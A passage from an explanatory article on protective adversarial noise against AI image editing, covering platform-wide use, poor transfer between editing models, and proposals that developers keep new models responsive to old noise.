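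A social network could take over much of this work by adding the noise to every photograph it displays, after its own processing. That would protect people who know nothing about the technique, including those in other people's pictures. It would also interfere with harmless edits by anyone who had only the displayed copy. *SPIN* (2026), which presents a similar method, warns that such noise could disrupt legitimate editing and encourages people to use it on images they own or have authority to protect.

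### When the editor changes

Noise computed for one model often fails on another. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) calls this a key challenge and proposes a method designed to work across models. Nasery and colleagues found that this method gave little protection against the three hosted editors. An owner can compute noise for several known editors at once, but can't do so for future ones.

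Salman and colleagues recognised this problem in 2023 and concluded that technical work alone wouldn't solve it. They proposed that developers offer tools for protecting pictures and train each new model to respond to the old noise as its predecessors did. Governments might have to require this. The proposal would move the burden from potential victims to the companies, but it gives up the main attraction of the noise, that it worked without the companies' cooperation. Users might also be able to fine-tune an open-weight model to remove the trained response.

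A model the stranger has already downloaded won't change, so noise that works against it should keep working. But the stranger can also save Mara's photograph now and edit it with a model released next year, and Mara can't update the noise in that copy.
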